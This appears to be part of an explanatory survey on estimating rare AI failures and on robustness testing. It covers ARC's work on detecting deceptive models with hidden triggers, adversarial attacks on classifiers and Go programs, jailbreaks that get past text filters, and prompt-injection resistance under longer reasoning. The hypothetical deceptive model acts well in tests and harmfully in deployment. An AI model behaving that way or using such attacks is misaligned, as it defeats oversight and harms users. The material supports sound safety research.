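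The adversary no longer has to factor anything, but the overseer has to look inside the model to predict how it would respond to an input that nobody can show it. An overseer who found the check for the factors could set its result to "true" and see what the model did next. But the check might be scattered through the network in a form that nobody recognizes, and forcing a network into an unusual state could make even a harmless model misbehave. Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened version of the model, so the scheme also has to prevent a deceptive model from approving its own behaviour.

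### Estimating tail risk

The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the model's structure, without finding an input that causes one. Let M be the model and C a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs. The goal is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x from a distribution D.

D can be the procedure a red team (a group hired to attack the model) uses to generate tests. The estimate then covers inputs the red team could have produced but didn't.

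Suppose C reports a catastrophe only if M's output is too large in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, testers find a feature inside M that makes the output too large in that direction and is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active with probability (1/100)^20 = 10^-40. Testers would need about 10^40 random inputs to see one failure, far more than the whole world could run in a century. But they can estimate each feature's rate to within about 10% from only 10,000 inputs, and multiplying the 20 estimates gives the probability of failure with a typical error of around 45%.

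The estimate depends on the features being independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that activates all 20 features together. Each feature's rate hardly changes, but the true probability of a catastrophe is at least 10^-9, which is 10^31 times the estimate. Because a hidden trigger makes features occur together, the estimator has to detect from the network's structure that they share a cause.

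A rough estimate of a model's failure probability might still be enough to expose deception. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident. A deceptive model takes them deliberately, and it will occasionally mistake a test for real use. If this raises its failure probability to 10^-12, compared with 10^-40 for a benign model, the estimate can be off by many orders of magnitude and still distinguish the two.

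One simple method estimates the distribution of a network's outputs layer by layer. It models the inputs as Gaussian (a bell curve), computes the means and correlations of the next layer's outputs, and treats those outputs as Gaussian again. This discards information about how the layers are related. Suppose one layer computes a complicated function h(x) that is 1 for half of all inputs, and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the results match. They always match, but the method treats the two results as independent and estimates a 50% probability of a match.

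Unless P = NP, no efficient method can accurately estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior for every model. Suppose a model M behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula with 100 clauses. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a reasonable guess if someone picked the formula at random, but it could be badly wrong if training selected the formula for a purpose.

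The Alignment Research Center's answer is to observe how the formula is chosen. That choice depends on some information, so an estimator that follows training step by step might be able to use the same information. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives obfuscation as a further reason to watch training, since the finished weights might reveal nothing useful.

The estimator also needs a distribution that gives the trigger some chance of appearing. For the model that waits until 2032, Hilton suggests randomizing details that testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least some of the articles would trigger the model. For cryptographic triggers, Hilton suggests defining the distribution by a condition, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". Nobody can efficiently sample from this distribution, but an estimator that works from the model's structure might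 not need samples. Estimation could then cover inputs that no bounded tester can generate, if someone thinks of the right condition.

### How the estimates compare with sampling

In 2024, methods that looked inside the model still performed worse than other methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on small language models. Its harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model picking a particular word, such as "tree", as its top choice for the next word. Hilton says that these events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and that each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model.

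Importance sampling performed best. It draws more of its samples from inputs that seem likely to cause the event, then corrects for the bias. The best method based on the model's internals came second, ahead of plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, so it can't help with a trigger like RSA-2048.

The Alignment Research Center aimed to match or beat plain sampling with "mechanistic" methods, which never assume that unseen inputs resemble the ones already tried. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose there is reason to expect a network's average output to be 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Plain sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs but still expect an average of 0 on the rest, giving 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, unless it found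 a structural reason for the pattern. This caution matters with a deceptive model because its behaviour in tests is meant to mislead.

By 2026 the Center had beaten plain sampling on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks where every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The method tracks means, correlations and higher-order quantities called cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian, through the network. The paper proves that for a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, and for small enough target errors, the method can match the accuracy of sampling about n times faster. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

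The method's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it can sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples. If N is a million, that probability is one in 100 million, and a million samples would have only a 1% chance of including the event.

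Networks with random weights are the easiest to analyse, because they contain no learned behaviour and no deliberate trigger. The method starts by assuming that activity in the network is nearly Gaussian, and training can make it far from Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good methods are hard to design for even tiny trained networks. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the page for a contest on random networks, says that the Center's methods also break down as the number of layers grows.

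*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a contest entry, scored 4.2 times better than the sampling baseline. It used the same carefully chosen inputs for every network, which makes sampling more efficient but doesn't help testers find a trigger that their inputs don't contain.

Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that broadly surpasses humans makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding these explanations is feasible.

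## Compute and effort budgets in actual robustness tests

Developers can't yet work out a trained model's failure probabilities from its structure, so they rely on tests in which someone searches for failures and eventually stops. The search may end after a set number of queries, when the processor time or money runs out, or when a contractor's shift ends. Every robustness test therefore has a bounded adversary, even if the published results don't mention the bound.

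### What a passed test shows

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs from a generator and the system handles all of them correctly. By the 3/m rule for m clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that generator. This doesn't limit the failure rate on inputs from any other generator. If the first generator writes questions in English, the system might still fail on every question from one that writes the same questions in Welsh.

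A proof that no polynomial-time attacker succeeds would cover even algorithms that nobody has thought of, but it would not set a numerical limit on the attacker's compute. A test does set one, though its result covers only the search procedures that the testers ran. Testers can learn whether a larger budget would help an attacker by measuring how the success rate grows with the budget. They have no general way to find out whether a better procedure would succeed within the same budget, except by trying to devise one.

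### Minutes of human effort

In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how many minutes people needed to find a failure. Their system, built at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier blocked any continuation in which a character got hurt. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. Contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier, and the researchers retrained it on those examples over three rounds. The average time to find a new failure roughly doubled (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

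| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without software help | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With an editing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Random testing didn't detect this improvement. The researchers also had people label 100,033 ordinary story continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these.

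A time limit works much like a limit on the number of random draws. If failures occur randomly at a constant average rate, a tester who finds none in T minutes can conclude with 95% confidence that the average time to find one is at least about T/3. An hour without a failure therefore rules out only averages below about 20 minutes, the average time contractors needed against the original classifier. Showing that the average is at least 44 minutes would take more than two hours without a failure.

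The result also depends on who searches for failures. When Ziegler and colleagues used the editing tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than their contractors did, partly because they had different ideas about where to look. Doubling the time needed to find a failure isn't enough if a single failure is a catastrophe, because at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor would still find about 92 in a 40-hour week.

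### Go programs and their adversaries

Go allows a cleaner comparison, because every game has a clear winner and computers can do all the searching. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network but couldn't read its weights. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players.

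The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges certain ring-shaped groups of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The search took thousands of GPU-days, but people could then reuse its result without repeating the search, as they can with a published failing input.

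KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then won almost no games. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it won 47% of games against the improved program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for a Go program: continued training on adversarial positions by the program's developer, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three. One adversary, trained with 6% of the compute used for the developer's improved program, won 91% of games against that program, but did worse when the program searched more before each move.

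Against the system that had been through nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when the system used 512 steps of search per move but only 4% at 4,096 steps, and further training didn't help. A different adversary, trained with 26% of the system's compute, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps. A tester who had tried only the first adversary would have wrongly concluded that the system was nearly safe at 4,096 steps.

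Defending against any one known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the system to resist them. The attackers still won at the end with a slightly different version of the same attack, because the defence didn't generalize. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, which would require a way of finding them that uses far less compute.

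### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Three of the intermediate systems in the nine-round experiment appeared more robust than the final one. But the last adversary beat all of the systems, so Tseng and colleagues think those three appeared more robust only because the adversaries trained against them got stuck.

Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recently published defences. Seven of them relied on disrupting the usual methods of searching for failures, which made failures harder to find without removing them. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

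Some evaluators of language-model defences repeated this mistake by using fixed lists of attacks, and others by using weak search methods that took no account of the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and others designed attacks for 12 recent defences and got past them with success rates above 90%. The original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

Whether a test uses a fixed list of attacks or an elaborate search, the compute and effort needed for the best known attack are only an upper limit on what the least demanding possible attack would need. Cryptographers face the same problem, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. But people have looked for faster factoring methods for decades, while the only people to have attacked a new defence may be its designers.

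Boreiko and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter even when the threat model stays the same. They built a filter that rejects unnatural text, judged by how rarely its pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or word fragments) occur in a collection of a trillion tokens. The filter lets through 99.9% of ordinary texts. They then adapted five existing attacks to get past it. Against Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, four of the attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, but the fifth succeeded 80% of the time. A tester who used only the other four would have underestimated the model's vulnerability by a factor of ten.

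The filter reduced the strongest attack's average success rate across ten models only from 89% to 82%. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had reported low attack success rates against a similar filter, and Boreiko and colleagues say that result created a false sense of security.

They also deliberately chose a filter that needs little compute. Using a large language model to judge each text would increase the compute needed for every attempt, and they worry that this would make models look more robust than they are. Ehghaghi and colleagues, however, want defenders to make attacks require more resources. This protects a system only if no less demanding attack exists, and it also increases the resources needed for testing. If academic testers can run a thousand attempts and a criminal group can run a million, a compute-heavy filter may stop the testers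 from finding failures that the criminals will find.

### How the costs of attack and defence grow

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the average number of arithmetic operations an attack has used by the time it succeeds on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5. The most computationally demanding of three attacks needed 20 trillion operations against the smaller model and 400 trillion against the larger one. The least demanding attack's total rose only from 8 trillion to 23 trillion. Much of the twentyfold increase arises because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes more computation to run, so it doesn't mean that the larger model is twenty times better at resisting attacks.

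These budgets are very small. A full run of the most expensive attack took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. The success rate stayed below 50% for some models, but the attacker could query the model only ten times per request, so this is little evidence of how those models would hold up against an attacker who has a week.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both use more compute. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, and repeatedly attacked and retrained them. They then measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than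 twice the compute to keep the same success rate.

The compute an attacker needs grows roughly as D^s, where D is the defender's compute and s is less than 1. If s were 1/2, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would make the attacker use only ten times as much. However, larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack.

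The exponent doesn't determine which side uses more compute in total, because the defender trains a model once and the attacker needs compute for every input. In one spam experiment, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute per email succeeded half of the time. Adversarial training reduced the success rate to below 10% and used only as much compute as attacking ten emails. These measurements also apply to particular methods, unlike the quadratic-gap theorem, which covers every strategy within a size limit.

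The researchers had trained the models on attacks that altered the end of the input, and the defence was less effective when attacks altered other parts. Larger models still did well when the altered part came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted alterations at the beginning. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same data to calculate how much defence compute it takes to reduce an attack's success rate to 10%, including the compute used to find attacks to train on. Larger spam classifiers needed a smaller share of their original training compute to reach this target, but no model reached it when the defender trained only on a weaker attack.

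### Giving the defender more time to think

A defender can also spend more compute on each input after it arrives, as in the active defences of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason in text before they answer. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts. On many tasks with clear rules, the success rate of an attack with fixed resources fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

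They also asked 40 people to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers collected only 20 successful prompts per level, so each average could easily be off by a fifth. When they tried successful prompts from one level on the others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

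More reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. Attackers who wanted harmful information could often rephrase a request so that answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can use extra time to apply a clear law more reliably but not to fix a vague one.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar results for 12 openly available models. In one test, each model had to ignore an instruction inserted into a document. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens and about 75% with a limit of 16,000. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

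The benefit of longer reasoning disappears if attackers can read the reasoning and use what it contains. Each additional token is another chance for the model to write down something it should keep secret. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance that the reasoning reveals it is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, one model's reasoning was free of inserted instructions about 90% of the time at the lowest reasoning limit and less than 20% of the time at the highest. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to steal a password can benefit from seeing it in the reasoning, but someone trying to make the model send an email still needs the model to send it.

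Longer reasoning helped much less with altered images. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that on one set of altered photographs, a version of o1 that could read images still made mistakes 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning tested, down from 46% initially. Their explanation is that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model fairly robust, since a model that can't make sense of an altered image can't apply its instructions to it.

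To test this, they took three models with different amounts of adversarial training and repeated a defensive instruction five times in the prompt, a crude way to increase computation. They counted how many search steps an attacker needed. The average rose only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training, but from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with the most. A second experiment, in which the models reasoned step by step about 200 altered photographs, gave weaker evidence. Reasoning corrected 13 more answers than it spoiled for the model without adversarial training, compared with 19 and 22 for the other two.

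Search before each move plays a similar role in Go, and it also has diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues let KataGo search 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Their adversary still won 72% of 50 games, compared with 97% when KataGo did about 1/2,400 as much search.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Even without an attacker, a system in use receives far more inputs than its testers can try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate the resulting risk from a small sample. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on another. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each test question would cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. They then used the highest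 of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

In these extreme cases, −log Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, where Q(n) is the failure probability that only one question in n exceeds. The method extrapolates this pattern. For example, suppose that one question in 100 has a failure probability above 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in n. One question in 10,000 should then exceed 10^-2, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10^-1. Asking 1,000 such questions once each would probably produce no failures, but the forecast would still show that about one question in 100,000 is likely to fail at least one time in ten.

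The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Across all sample sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all of the questions instead of concentrating on the extremes.

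The total risk can also be high when no single question is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Forecasts can help testers decide how to spend a fixed budget. One experiment used them to choose between many questions from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

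Jones and colleagues assume that test questions come from the same distribution as questions in actual use, which is false when an attacker studies the model and adjusts the questions. They also checked their forecasts only on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test sample, while a popular service may receive billions of questions a day. Finally, the method works only if the model's responses to the riskiest test questions give some hint of how it would respond to worse ones. Testing gives no such hint if the model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, so forecasting from samples can't replace estimates based on the model's internals.

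A forecast also doesn't give developers an example of the failure to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of a model's rare unwanted behaviours, and counts how many times each method runs the model. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples the model's responses until enough of them show the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on those. If the behaviour occurs once in a million responses, the baseline needs about a million responses for each example.
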